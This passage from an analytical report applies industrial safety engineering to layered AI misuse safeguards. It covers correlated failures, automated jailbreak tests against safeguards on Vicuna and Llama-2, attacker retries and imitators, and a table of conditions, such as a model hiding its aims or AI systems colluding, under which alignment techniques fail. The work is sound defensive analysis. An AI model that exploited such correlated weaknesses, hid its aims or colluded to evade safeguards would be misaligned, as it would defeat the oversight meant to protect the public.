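Khlaaf rejects the use of hardware safety methods for AI, including the fault trees from the last section. These methods assume that parts fail at random and that engineers understand what each part does. AI failures are systematic, and measuring them as if they were random does not reveal the design problems that cause them. The usual software methods do not solve the problem either, because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. She recommends assessing the whole system for each intended use, within stated operating conditions, just as regulators approve a particular aircraft design rather than aircraft in general.

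Her objection and Braband and Schäbe's proposal can be reconciled. A model may give the same wrong answer every time it receives a certain input, which is a systematic failure. But if the inputs come from a stable population, the proportion that cause failures is also stable, and testers can estimate it by sampling. The resulting PFD applies only to that model and that population. The company can use it to compare two classifiers on the same set of attacks, but not to predict how either will perform against new kinds of attack. It also cannot assume that two copies of a classifier will be more reliable than one, because both may fail on the same inputs.

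Khlaaf's recommendation is hard to apply to the hosted model, which the company sells for almost any purpose. The company could at least write separate safety cases for ordinary accounts and for laboratories with looser limits, since their users and safeguards differ.

### The standards now in preparation

The 61508 Association expects a third edition of IEC 61508 in early 2027 (*Standards Development*). Voting on the new edition's general part is due to close on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026).

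The new edition sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I with existing safety standards. Class II requires additional methods, which are available. No adequate set of methods is known for class III. The draft scope in BSI's *BS EN IEC 61508-1 ED3* includes class I, but includes class II only in combination with a separate AI specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. A company could apply a SIL to the hardware that runs a class III model, but the SIL would not cover the model's answers. A large language model that has to recognise dangerous requests probably belongs in class III today, because there is no accepted method for showing that it will recognise the next one. The draft also leaves precautions against malicious people, the hosted model's main threat, to other standards.

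The separate specification is still in preparation. It follows a technical report (ISO/IEC, 2024) on three uses of AI: inside a safety function, in equipment protected by a non-AI safety function, and as a tool for designing safety functions. According to DIN, the German standards body, the first part of the specification sets requirements for all three uses. In April 2026, ISO/IEC closed comments on a draft of the third part, which contains worked examples.

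AI companies could divide the work of safety assurance as carmakers already do. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) explains that a specification called ISO/PAS 8800 covers the AI model, while the car industry's version of IEC 61508 covers the ordinary components around it. For the hosted model, the program that sends every message to the classifier and the one that closes a banned account are ordinary software, so the company could develop both by established methods. It would then have solid grounds to claim that no message bypasses the classifier, but it would still need trials to measure how often the classifier is wrong.

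### Levels of danger and levels of reliability

AI companies use levels too, but these mostly grade how dangerous a model is.

| Scale | What it grades | Numerical failure target |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 to 4 | How reliable a safety function must be | Yes, for random hardware failures |
| Aviation's levels A to E | How severe a failure would be, and so how carefully to develop the software | Yes, for the aircraft function |
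| Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2; OpenAI's High and Critical | What a model could help someone do, or do itself | No |
| Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards | Which protections a dangerous model needs | No |

Aviation is the closest match, since it requires stricter development where a failure would be more severe. But aviation also limits how often the function as a whole may fail. Without such a limit, two companies could each assign a model the same danger level and install a classifier, and one classifier might miss ten times as many attacks as the other.

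A company also cannot convert a test score directly into a SIL. Astra's refusals failed in 8.5% of OpenAI's jailbreak tests, a rate within the SIL 1 band. But to claim SIL 1, OpenAI would also need to show that its development process met the standard and that the tests represented the demands Astra would face. A developer can still follow the same order of work by using the danger level to estimate the possible harm, calculating how often the safeguards may fail, and publishing that figure before testing them.

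## Checking that the layers do not fail together

The risk calculation for the hosted model multiplied the failure rates of refusals, the classifier and monitoring, each 0.1, to get 0.001. This is correct only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not make the next more likely to fail. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several safeguards at once. If such causes exist, the true failure rate can be many times higher than 0.001.

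### Redundancy, diversity and the beta factor

Redundancy means installing more than one barrier for the same job. Two identical shut-off trips on a petrol tank protect well against random faults, such as a sensor burning out, but poorly against anything that affects both, such as a faulty batch of valves or a technician who sets both sensors wrongly. Diversity means using different kinds of barrier, such as a float switch and a radar gauge from different makers, so that fewer causes can disable both.

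Layer-of-protection analysis gives no credit to a layer that relies on a component that has already failed, but two trips can share a weakness without sharing a component. Engineers allow for this with the beta factor. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) defines it as the probability, given that one channel has failed, that a common cause takes out the other channels too. If each of two trips has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 and the beta factor is 10%, the probability that a common cause defeats both is 0.001, ten times the 0.0001 probability that both fail independently.

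- Both trips fail from a shared cause: 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001
- Both trips fail separately: (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 0.00008
- Total: about 0.0011

Independent trips would have a joint PFD of 0.0001, so the shared causes make the pair 11 times as likely to fail on demand. A third identical trip would hardly help, because the 0.001 from shared causes would remain. If the operator instead replaced one trip with one of a different design and brought the beta factor down to 2%, the total PFD would fall to about 0.0003.

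### The flooding of Fukushima Daiichi

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in Japan had 13 emergency diesel generators for its six reactors. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake cut the station off from the grid, and the available generators started as intended. About 50 minutes later a tsunami roughly 14 metres high came over the sea defences and left the station with one usable generator, and three reactors melted down.

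Because the flood threatened the generators together, their failures were not independent. If they had been, and each generator had a 5% chance of failing, the chance of ten particular generators failing together would have been about 1 in 10 trillion. The generators were also less independent of the initiating event than they looked. They were there to supply power if the grid failed, and the same earthquake caused both the loss of grid power and the flood.

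The station's generators had some diversity. Seawater cooled most of them, but three used air. Two of those three stayed dry, but the water flooded the switchgear that carried their power to the reactors. The third kept running, and operators used it to cool reactors 5 and 6. To find the weakness in advance, an analyst would have had to trace the path from each generator to the pumps it supplied and check how high each part stood above the sea.

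### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

N-version programming applies diversity to software, where a second copy of a program would have the same faults as the first. Separate developers write programs to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter picks the majority answer. The method improves reliability only to the extent that the programs fail on different inputs.

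In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether 27 independently written programs failed independently, running a million tests on each. The programs were individually very reliable, but several failed on the same test substantially more often than independence would predict. In a passage that the engineer Jack Ganssle quotes, Knight and Leveson rejected the independence model at the 99% confidence level but limited that conclusion to the one problem they had studied.

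Programs written by AI show the same pattern. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) describes two recent preprints. In one, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, using 23 different models, write 48 programs to Knight and Leveson's original specification. Many of the programs failed together, mostly where the specification was hard or ambiguous. A majority vote among three programs still cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In the other preprint, a vote among five programs from different models gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the programs had failed independently.

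The company's written policy on which requests are dangerous is something like a specification for the hosted model too. If the policy is vague about a topic, the model's refusals, the classifier and the monitoring staff may all let the same request through, even if different teams built them. Ghanem points out that checking against a specification cannot establish whether the specification is right, however many models do the checking.

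### Why difficulty is enough

Safeguards can fail together even when they share no parts, training data or staff. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) credits Eckhardt and Lee with showing in 1985 that independently developed programs fail together more often than they would by chance. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, this happens because some inputs are hard for every developer to handle correctly.

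Suppose one in five dangerous attempts is hard to recognise, and the refusals and the classifier each miss half of the hard attempts and none of the easy ones. Each misses 10% of all attempts. Even if their mistakes on the hard attempts are unrelated, a quarter of those attempts, or 5% of the total, get past both. Multiplying the two overall miss rates would give only 1%.

Ghanem writes the correct probability that both layers fail as the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of their failure rates across inputs. The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other. Littlewood and Miller added that developers who use different methods can reduce the chance of joint failure. In the best case, the covariance is negative. If every attempt that was hard for the model was easy for the classifier, and vice versa, nothing would get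 past both.

The timing of proof tests affects the petrol tank's trips in the same way, with time since the last test taking the place of difficulty. Suppose two trips each have 0.02 hidden failures a year and are tested once a year. If technicians test both on the same day, both are most likely to be broken just before the next test, and the joint PFD is about 0.00013, instead of the 0.0001 found by multiplying their average PFDs. Testing them six months apart lowers it to about 0.00008.

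### The formula for two layers

When two layers see the same input and each either fails or works, an exact formula gives the chance that both fail. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply it to AI safeguards:

Joint failure = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the layers' failure rates, and ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they fail independently and 1 if they always fail together. With failure rates of 0.1 each and a correlation of 0.5, the joint failure rate is 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, compared with 0.01 if the layers failed independently. The second layer then misses 55% of the attempts that the first missed, instead of 10%.

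| Correlation | Both fail, at 0.1 each | Both fail, at 0.001 each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.000001 |
| 0.1 | 0.019 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.055 | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 |

Compared with independent failures, a correlation of 0.1 raises the joint failure rate roughly 2 times for the weaker pair and about 100 times for the stronger pair. Small correlations therefore matter most for reliable layers, whose joint failures are also the hardest to observe.

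When two layers have different failure rates, the correlation between their failures cannot reach 1. If one layer fails at a rate of 0.1 and the other at 0.01, the maximum is about 0.3. At that value, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses and so adds nothing, though a reviewer might take 0.3 for a mild correlation.

If the hosted model's refusals and classifier have a correlation of 0.5 and monitoring is independent of both, the frequency of harm rises from 1 in 10,000 a year to about 1 in 1,800. If monitoring also misses half of the hard attempts and none of the easy ones, as in the earlier example, 2.5% of attempts get past all three safeguards, and the frequency rises to 1 in 400 a year.

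If the company assumes that the three safeguards fail independently, it can run about 30 clean trials on each and multiply the results to claim a joint failure probability of 0.001, instead of running about 3,000 trials on the three together. But checking that assumption would also take thousands of trials, because joint failures would be so rare. Butler and Finelli raised this problem for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They concluded that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates, and that subjective arguments are not strong enough to replace the experiments.

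### Seven safeguards on two small models

Dependence between safeguards is easier to measure when they fail often. In August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed reported tests of seven safeguards on Vicuna-7B and Llama-2-7B, two small open models from 2023. They used 100 harmful requests and automated attackers that were given the identity of the safeguard they faced.

They attacked each safeguard separately, noted which requests got through, and calculated the correlation for all 21 pairs. A high correlation might only mean that the model answers some harmful requests more readily than others, so they also attacked the unprotected model three times and compared the runs. On Vicuna, those runs had an average correlation of 0.62. Only five pairs of safeguards scored higher, by at most 0.026, which is well within the variation between runs. So no pair was distinguishable from two runs of the same attack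 on the unprotected model.

This does not mean that the safeguards were independent, because they failed on many of the same requests. The experiment could not attribute these shared failures to how the safeguards worked. Among the 15 pairs of safeguards that did not include the strongest one, differences in how readily the unprotected model answered each request accounted for 71% of the average correlation. On Llama-2, the attacks succeeded too rarely to give a clear result.

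The 0.62 cannot go into the formula for two layers, because each safeguard faced inputs chosen to defeat it, and the formula needs both layers to receive the same input. Five of the seven safeguards were also weak, with no clear effect on the 74% success rate of attacks on unprotected Vicuna. The strongest, a separate model that classifies messages, cut that rate to 3%, but it failed too rarely for its correlation with the others to be informative. The study therefore does not show whether two strong safeguards would fail together.

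Alotaibi and Ahmed's results for whole stacks of safeguards are more useful to a developer. They used separate tests of each safeguard to estimate how a stack would perform, then tested the assembled stack.

| | Estimated from separate tests | Measured on the assembled stack |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests that got through, Vicuna, six safeguards | 47% | 57% |
| Harmful requests that got through, Llama-2, six safeguards | 1% | 6% |
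| Harmless requests refused, Vicuna, seven safeguards | 60% | 83% |

The six-safeguard stacks leave out the strongest safeguard. For harmful requests, the estimate is the share that got past every safeguard when each was tested separately, so it already accounts for safeguards failing on the same requests. The estimate was still too low because safeguards interact. For example, a safeguard that changes a prompt also changes what the next safeguard receives.

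Multiplying the six separate success rates on Vicuna would have given 14%, much further from the truth. Each rate already includes the model's own refusals, so multiplying them counts the refusals six times. The company that runs the hosted model would make the same mistake if it tested its classifier with the model behind it and then multiplied the result by the refusal rate.

The six safeguards together let through 57% of harmful requests, compared with 65% for the best one alone. None of the four pairs tested did better than its stronger member. A second layer can therefore add cost and false refusals without adding protection.

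The strongest safeguard's miss rate on Vicuna rose from 0.03 to 0.19 when the researchers switched to a different automated attacker, even though the new attacker had only about a thirtieth of the search budget. A risk calculation using 0.03 would have understated the miss rate against this attacker by a factor of about six, even before accounting for correlated failures between layers.

In an October 2026 study, Yang found that two model-based checks on an AI agent's actions gave about as much protection as 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, while a fixed-rule check plus one model-based check gave about as much as two. The study did not include an adaptive attacker, and its data could not establish that the checks were independent. If the result holds more widely, the hosted model would gain more from a safeguard that works differently than from a second classifier. Of its existing safeguards,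 the vetting team's phone call to a laboratory is the least like a classifier, but ordinary customers never go through vetting.

### Alignment techniques with shared weaknesses

The same question arises for techniques meant to stop an AI system from causing harm of its own accord. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the example of ten techniques that each fail with probability 0.1. The chance that all ten fail is 1 in 10 billion if they fail independently, but 1 in 10 if they always fail together.

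Dung and Mai compared seven techniques against seven conditions in which a technique might fail. Five of them show the pattern. Two train a model on ratings, one using ratings from people and the other using ratings from another AI. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model. In debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. Representation engineering finds and alters a model's internal representations of traits such as honesty.

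| Condition | Human ratings | AI ratings | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| The model learns early to hide its aims | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds | May fail |
| AI systems collude | Holds | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Training on a narrow task causes broad misbehaviour | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
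| Judging an answer is as hard as producing it | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | Holds |
| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail | May fail |

The seventh condition is that developers will not spend the resources a technique requires. This is not a problem for human ratings, AI ratings, weak-to-strong generalisation or representation engineering, but it may be one for debate.

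The first three techniques share almost all their weaknesses, which Dung and Mai attribute to their common training process and reliance on feedback. Debate and representation engineering complement each other better, and together would leave only the last row uncovered. But nobody has shown that debate works in a leading model, or that the two can be combined.

Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and its entries are judgements rather than measurements. Two techniques can share a weakness without their failures being highly correlated, if the condition that exposes the weakness is unlikely. But even an unlikely condition limits how much further layers can reduce the risk if it defeats them too. If it has a 1 in 50 chance of arising and would defeat all ten techniques, the chance of total failure is at least 1 in 50, however reliable the techniques are otherwise.

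A second layer helps whenever it stops anything the first lets through, even if their failures are correlated. Alotaibi and Ahmed make this point about safeguards in general, without discussing Dung and Mai. If each layer fails 10% of the time and the correlation between their failures is 0.5, adding the second cuts the overall failure rate from 10% to 5.5%. This is consistent with Dung and Mai's view, since they say a layer adds nothing only when the correlation is perfect. They advise favouring techniques that fail in different conditions, even if those techniques are less reliable individually. The formula supports this advice, because an independent second layer that fails 30% of the time would bring the overall rate down to 3%, compared with 5.5% for the more reliable but correlated layer.

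### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should first list what each pair of safeguards has in common. Ghanem suggests comparing training data, the underlying model, the training method and vendor, the surrounding software, the method of checking, and the standard that each system checks against. Buying the classifier from another vendor removes only some of the common features, because vendors often train on much of the same public text. For the hosted model, the list should also include the staff who run each safeguard and the servers it runs on.

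The company should then show how all the safeguards performed on the same attempts. Suppose testers run 1,000 campaigns against the hosted model. The refusals fail in 100, the classifier fails in 100, and both fail in 55. If the failures were independent, we would expect both to fail in about 10. Ghanem proposes dividing the observed rate of joint failure by the expected rate, which gives 5.5 here. A result near 1 would be consistent with independence, provided there were enough joint failures to judge.

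The company can also multiply the miss rates if it measures each safeguard only on the campaigns that the earlier ones let through. In this example, the classifier misses 55 of the 100 campaigns that got past the refusals, so the joint miss rate is 0.1 × 0.55 = 0.055. Testers would then measure monitoring on those 55 campaigns. This calculation is correct however correlated the safeguards' failures are, but fewer campaigns are left to test at each step.

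Testing each layer separately can miss interactions between them, so the assessor should also ask for a test of the complete system, as Yang recommends and as Alotaibi and Ahmed do too. The test should include more than one kind of attacker, and the company should report the results for each separately, because an average could hide a sixfold difference like the one on Vicuna. The report should give the rate of false refusals and the results of a run with the safeguards switched off, which show how many of the attempts would have succeeded without them. The company should repeat the test after retraining any safeguard. If it retrains the model and the classifier on the same newly found jailbreaks, both may improve while their remaining failures become more alike.

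If the company has no joint results, the assessor can ask it to recalculate the risk with less favourable assumptions. For the hosted model, a correlation of 0.5 between failures of the refusals and the classifier gives about 1 in 1,800 a year. Counting all three safeguards as a single layer with a failure rate of 0.1 gives 1 in 100 a year. If only the original figure of 1 in 10,000 meets the target, the safety case depends on the safeguards failing independently, and the company has to supply evidence that they do.

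## Where a deliberate attacker breaks the calculation

Even if the hosted model's three safeguards fail independently, the estimate of one successful attack in 10,000 years still depends on assumptions that engineers made about equipment. A petrol gauge sticks about once in ten years, at random times, whether or not the tank has an alarm. But someone who wants to cause mass harm is an adaptive adversary, who can study the safeguards, choose when to attack, and try a different method after a failed attempt.

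Writers on AI security still use the engineers' formula. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) multiplies the miss rates of successive layers to get the chance that an attack succeeds, and corrects the result where the layers do not fail independently. That correction addresses only one of the formula's assumptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is more cautious. It concludes that defence in depth "may be needed" because single safeguards have limits, but finds little evidence on how well safeguards work in real use and reports that attacks on them still succeed relatively often. The first edition, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), warned that defence in depth was unlikely to be sufficient on its own, though it was discussing systemic risks, not attackers.

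### No stable rate of attempts

The calculation for the hosted model starts with ten serious attempts a year. An engineer can take a gauge's failure rate from past records, because the estimate does not affect how often the gauge fails. But the number of people who try to misuse a model depends partly on how likely they think they are to succeed, and the company's safety case could change their minds.

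*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives an example in which a defender's experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to work. He chooses the middle one, so the attacks that the experts thought most likely never happen. A different attacker, with no idea what will work, might copy the defender's top choice, in which case even a random ranking would come true.

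Timing causes a similar problem. An overfill trip that is broken 1% of the time has a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 only if overfills happen at times unrelated to the trip's condition. If an attacker can tell when the trip is broken and waits until then to cause an overfill, the PFD is 1. Brown and Cox point out that patient attackers attack less often but are more likely to succeed when they do, so an analyst can't estimate the number of attacks and their success rate separately.

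American nuclear regulators left sabotage out of their safety goals because they saw "no basis on which to provide a measure of risk". Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa quote this passage in *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (2024), a study of cyberattacks on nuclear plants. They conclude that a plant cannot credibly base its safety on the claim that an attack is unlikely. They would prefer to rely on how difficult an attack is, but did not yet have a working measure of difficulty.

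### The weakest path

Accident analysts weight each sequence by how often it starts. When attackers can choose the sequence, most of the weight shifts to the least protected one. In the hosted model's bowtie, that could be the thief's line, which has none of the company's safeguards, so adding safeguards for ordinary accounts does not stop a thief.

Attackers can also choose which kind of attack to use within a line. Suppose the company measured its joint PFD of 0.001 on a mixture of test campaigns. Nine in ten were of familiar kinds, which got through once in 10,000 tries, and the rest were of an unusual kind, which got through once in 100. That average depends on the mixture, which real attackers control. If they all use the unusual kind, the PFD rises to 0.01 although no safeguard has changed. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) recommends separate measurements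 for each type of attack when assessing intrusion detectors, which watch computer networks for break-ins.

Even the effective number of barriers can depend on the method of attack. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers find the address behind a website's name. The system can keep working if any one server survives. Accidental fires at 13 distant sites would be almost independent, and physically attacking every site would take nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one. But if all the servers shared a software flaw, defeating all 13 would take hardly more effort than defeating one.

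A defender may also not know which path is weakest. Brown and Cox imagine an attacker who has the resources for only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the death toll of one plan to 100,000 or of both to 200,000. The defender's best choice depends on whether the attacker can find out in advance if B will work, and switch to A if it won't.

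| Defence | Expected deaths if the attacker must guess | Expected deaths if the attacker can check B |
|---|---|---|
| Everything on B | 60,000 | 180,000 |
| Split between A and B | 120,000 | 144,000 |

A defender using a standard analysis predicts that the attacker will choose B and puts the whole defence there. Brown and Cox advise choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss when the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, which here means splitting the defence. Better information for the attacker can also help the defender. If the attacker could check both plans, there would be a 28% chance that he would find neither would work and give up, a deterrent effect with no equivalent in accident analysis.

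### A thousand tries

The calculation for the hosted model also assumes that each person tries once. With a joint PFD of 0.001, the chance that at least one of 1,000 independent tries gets past all three safeguards is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.63. If ten people a year each try 1,000 times, and each person who gets through has a 0.01 chance of turning the help into a successful attack, the expected number of attacks is 10 × 0.63 × 0.01, or about 0.06 a year. That is about one attack every 16 years instead of one every 10,000.

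In practice, one person's tries are not independent, because they share the same goal and skills and may run into the same strengths in the safeguards. The right-hand column below shows the case where one person in ten has a 1% chance of success on each try and the others have none, so the average chance on a first try is still 0.001.

| Tries by each person | Attacks a year, same chance for everyone | Attacks a year, only one person in ten can succeed |
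|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.006 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0.01 |

At 1,000 tries, assuming independence overstates the risk by a factor of about six in this example. It also overstates the risk if staff ban people after a few failures and can keep them from returning.

Learning has the opposite effect. If a person learns from each failure, so that the chance of success rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.01 over 100 tries, the chance of getting through at least once is about 42%, compared with under 10% if the chance stayed at 0.001. Assuming independence probably overstates the risk from someone who keeps repeating much the same request and understates it for someone skilled and persistent. So 0.06 is neither an upper limit nor a best estimate, but the one-try figure of 0.0001 is clearly too low for anyone who persists.

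To get back to 0.0001 with 1,000 independent tries per person, the company would need a joint PFD of one in a million. Supporting that with 95% confidence would take about three million trials without a failure. Limiting each person to ten tries would lower the calculated risk to 0.001 without making the safeguards more accurate, if the company could enforce the limit.

Retries also weaken the case for a second classifier that stops 90% of the attempts that get past the other safeguards. It cuts the risk by 90% only if each person tries once. If everyone makes 1,000 independent tries, it cuts the risk by 85%, and if everyone makes 10,000, it cuts the risk by only 37%.

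### One success, many imitators

One person who gets past an AI safeguard can tell others how, whereas a gauge that sticks at one depot doesn't make gauges at other depots more likely to stick. Littlewood and Strigini note that intruders may exploit a newly discovered security hole intensively until someone fixes it. They therefore treat the time until the first successful intrusion separately from the intrusions that follow.

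If ten people each try once a year, one of them gets past the hosted model's safeguards about once a century. Suppose that person publishes the method and 100 others use it successfully before the company fixes the weakness. The expected number of people who get help rises from 0.01 a year to about 1, and if the imitators are as capable as the first person, the frequency of harm rises from 0.0001 to 0.01 a year.

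The speed of repair then matters as much as the PFD. If 100 imitators arrive each month and the company fixes the weakness within a day, about three get through, and the frequency of harm is roughly 0.0004. But the company cannot start a repair until it notices the first success, and noticing may take much longer than a day.

### Effort moves elsewhere

Strengthening a barrier may simply send attackers to a different one. Brown and Cox show with invented records how this can mislead a defender.

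| Successful attacks | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary attackers | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups succeed about twice as often with B as with A. B looks safer in the bottom row only because skilled attackers have rarely used it, so a defender who sees only that row will strengthen the defences against A. If everyone who used A switched to B and succeeded at the rates in the table, about 920 of the 1,100 would succeed, up from 505. With real data, a defender would hesitate to rely on a rate of 91% from 11 attacks, but the example depends only on the possibility that the groups differ.

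The hosted model's records have the same weakness, because they cover only what people have chosen to try. If impostors rarely pass vetting, the vetting may be good, or skilled attackers may have found it easier to use ordinary accounts. The company might not learn which explanation is right until it improves the classifier and skilled attackers start posing as laboratories to apply for access.

A new barrier can still help when attackers switch paths, as long as their next-best path is harder than the original one was. Suppose the company cuts an attacker's chance of success on the weakest path from 0.1 to 0.001, and the chance on the next-weakest path is 0.05. An attacker who can switch freely now has a 0.05 chance of success, so the barrier has halved the overall risk, although it reduced the chance of success on the original path a hundredfold.

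### Aiming for the worst outcome

The tank calculation includes a factor of 0.5 for the chance that the vapour ignites with people present. In an accident, whether this happens depends on luck. An attacker who wanted to kill people would choose a time when they were present and make sure the vapour ignited, so the factor would be close to 1.

Many American assessments of terrorism risk multiply threat (the probability of an attack), vulnerability (the probability that it succeeds) and consequence (the harm if it does). Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"*, objects that this product ignores correlations among its factors. Suppose a station is quiet half the time and busy the other half. In quiet hours it holds 100 people, and an attack has a 10% chance of success. In busy hours it holds 900, and the chance is 30% because the guards are overstretched.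 If a successful attack kills everyone there, multiplying average vulnerability by average consequence gives 0.2 × 500, or 100 expected deaths per attack. The true figure is 140 for attacks at random times and 270 if the attacker chooses the busy hours.

Deliberate attacks can also have outcomes that are missing from accident records. Youngblood and his co-authors worry that attackers could cause failures in a nuclear plant that nobody would expect to see at random. Marszal and McGlone (2019), in *Security PHA Review for Consequence-Based Cybersecurity*, object that existing cyber risk analysis for process plants lacks an initiating event, faces infinite potential outcomes, and has a problem with the frequency of deliberate attack. These are serious difficulties for layer-of-protection analysis, which needs a starting event, a frequency for it and a finite list of sequences to add up. Marszal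 and McGlone propose a review based on consequences instead.

### The dispute over probability

After the attacks of September 2001, the US Department of Homeland Security adopted probabilistic methods that originated in reactor safety. Cox argued in 2008 that assigning probabilities directly to the actions of intelligent people could give ambiguous or mistaken results. He recommended two-level models, in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses a defence accordingly.

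In *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010), Ezell, Bennett and colleagues defended the probabilistic approach. They accepted that terrorists may adapt to defences and suggested adding tools such as game theory, but considered expected losses a useful first indicator of risk. They also argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, whether it concerns terrorism, an earthquake or an engineering failure.

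Brown and Cox wrote their examples to refute that last claim. Ezell responded that intelligence analysts obviously consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples did not prove that the proposed alternatives would work on real problems. In *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011), Brown and Cox answered that analysts cannot consider knowledge they don't have, and that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right on both points, but their answer does not show that the alternatives work on real problems, which was Ezell's other objection.

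They also disagreed about how well people can forecast conflict. Ezell cited a government crisis-warning project with a standard of 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation of the project that found a naive model relying largely on past events could come close to that standard while missing every new outbreak of conflict. An AI company could be misled in the same way, because a forecaster who predicts every year that nobody will use the hosted model for a catastrophic attack will have a perfect record until the first attack.

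Littlewood and Strigini had already defended probability on other grounds, against the objection that attacks are deliberate and therefore not random. They reply that the system's owner does not know when the next successful attack will come, even if the attacker knows exactly what he intends. Probability can describe the owner's uncertainty as a strength of belief, even about an event that happens only once. They also ask what people who reject probability mean when they call a system "sufficiently secure".

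Littlewood and Strigini value explicit probabilities partly because other people can then examine and challenge the reasoning. They do not expect precise forecasts from them, and they concede that statistics are almost no use for assessing a one-off attack by a hostile government. Their view is compatible with much of what Brown and Cox say. The company may write down "ten attempts a year" as a belief and give its reasons, but it should not allocate its safeguards as if it had measured the number. It should check whether its choice of safeguards still looks sensible if there are 1,000 attempts, or if every attacker takes the weakest path.

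Dropping probability altogether also causes problems. *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* criticises American officials for concentrating on worst cases and exaggerating terrorists' abilities, in a decade when extra spending on domestic security exceeded a trillion dollars. An AI company that assumed every user was a brilliant and tireless attacker would block many genuine scientists.

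### What still behaves statistically

Many people who trigger a safeguard are not adaptive adversaries. A student asks a dangerous question out of curiosity and gives up after a refusal. A scientist pastes in a hazardous protocol without thinking, or an engineer disconnects the classifier by mistake. The company can count such events and estimate their rates, so the layer calculation works reasonably well for them. Littlewood and Strigini similarly argue that recreational vandalism by large crowds produces plenty of data and is probably predictable, as elections often are.

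Low-skilled opportunists can belong to this group too, but only while no working method is in circulation. Once someone publishes one, the opportunists' past failure rate no longer predicts their future success. They may also account for little of the total risk. Suppose 1,000 opportunists a year each try once, and those who get help have a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out an attack. They add 0.00001 attacks a year, while ten determined people who try 1,000 times each add 0.06. The company could measure the opportunists' behaviour very accurately and still know almost nothing about the risk from determined attackers, so its safety case should estimate the two groups separately.

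The effectiveness of barriers that limit harm depends less on the attacker's choices. The wall around a petrol tank holds a spill whether a valve stuck or somebody opened it. Brown and Cox favour resilience for this reason, since systems that withstand disruption or recover quickly reduce the harm from attacks, accidents and natural disasters. If better hospitals and faster outbreak detection cut the deaths from an engineered disease by 90%, the expected toll also falls by 90%, whether the attack rate is 0.0001 or 0.06 a year.

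This applies to some barriers on the right of the bowtie more than others. A supplier's order checks share some of the classifier's weaknesses, because an attacker has to deal with the supplier directly and can try again or choose another supplier. A hospital's ability to treat patients is much harder to avoid, though an attacker might pick a disease that hospitals treat badly. The AI company can claim credit for hospitals only if it has evidence from the people who run them.

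## How these industries protect against attackers

Nobody can reliably estimate how often attacks will happen, so these industries use different methods for attacks than for accidents. Nuclear regulators describe an attacker that each site must be able to defeat. Chemical engineers search for accidents that an intruder could cause through the plant's computers, and add barriers that no computer controls. Aviation relies on many layers of security, and its history shows how attackers respond to them.

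### The design basis threat

A design basis threat is a description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat, including their numbers, skills and tools. American regulations have contained one since 1979, according to the NRC. The operator must show that its fences, alarms and guards would stop these attackers, but does not have to estimate how likely an attack is.

The government decides who this attacker is, because it has the intelligence and because operators have to pay for the defences. *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), sets out the procedure. Intelligence agencies, police, the armed forces and the nuclear regulator pool what they know about possible attackers and turn it into a design basis threat.

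1. Drop attackers who could not cause an unacceptable release of radiation, or who have no motive to. The site's existing defences are not a reason to drop anyone, because the operator might later remove a defence that the threat no longer called for.
2. Group the rest into types. Each type should combine traits that could realistically occur together, which rules out simply adding up the worst traits of every group.
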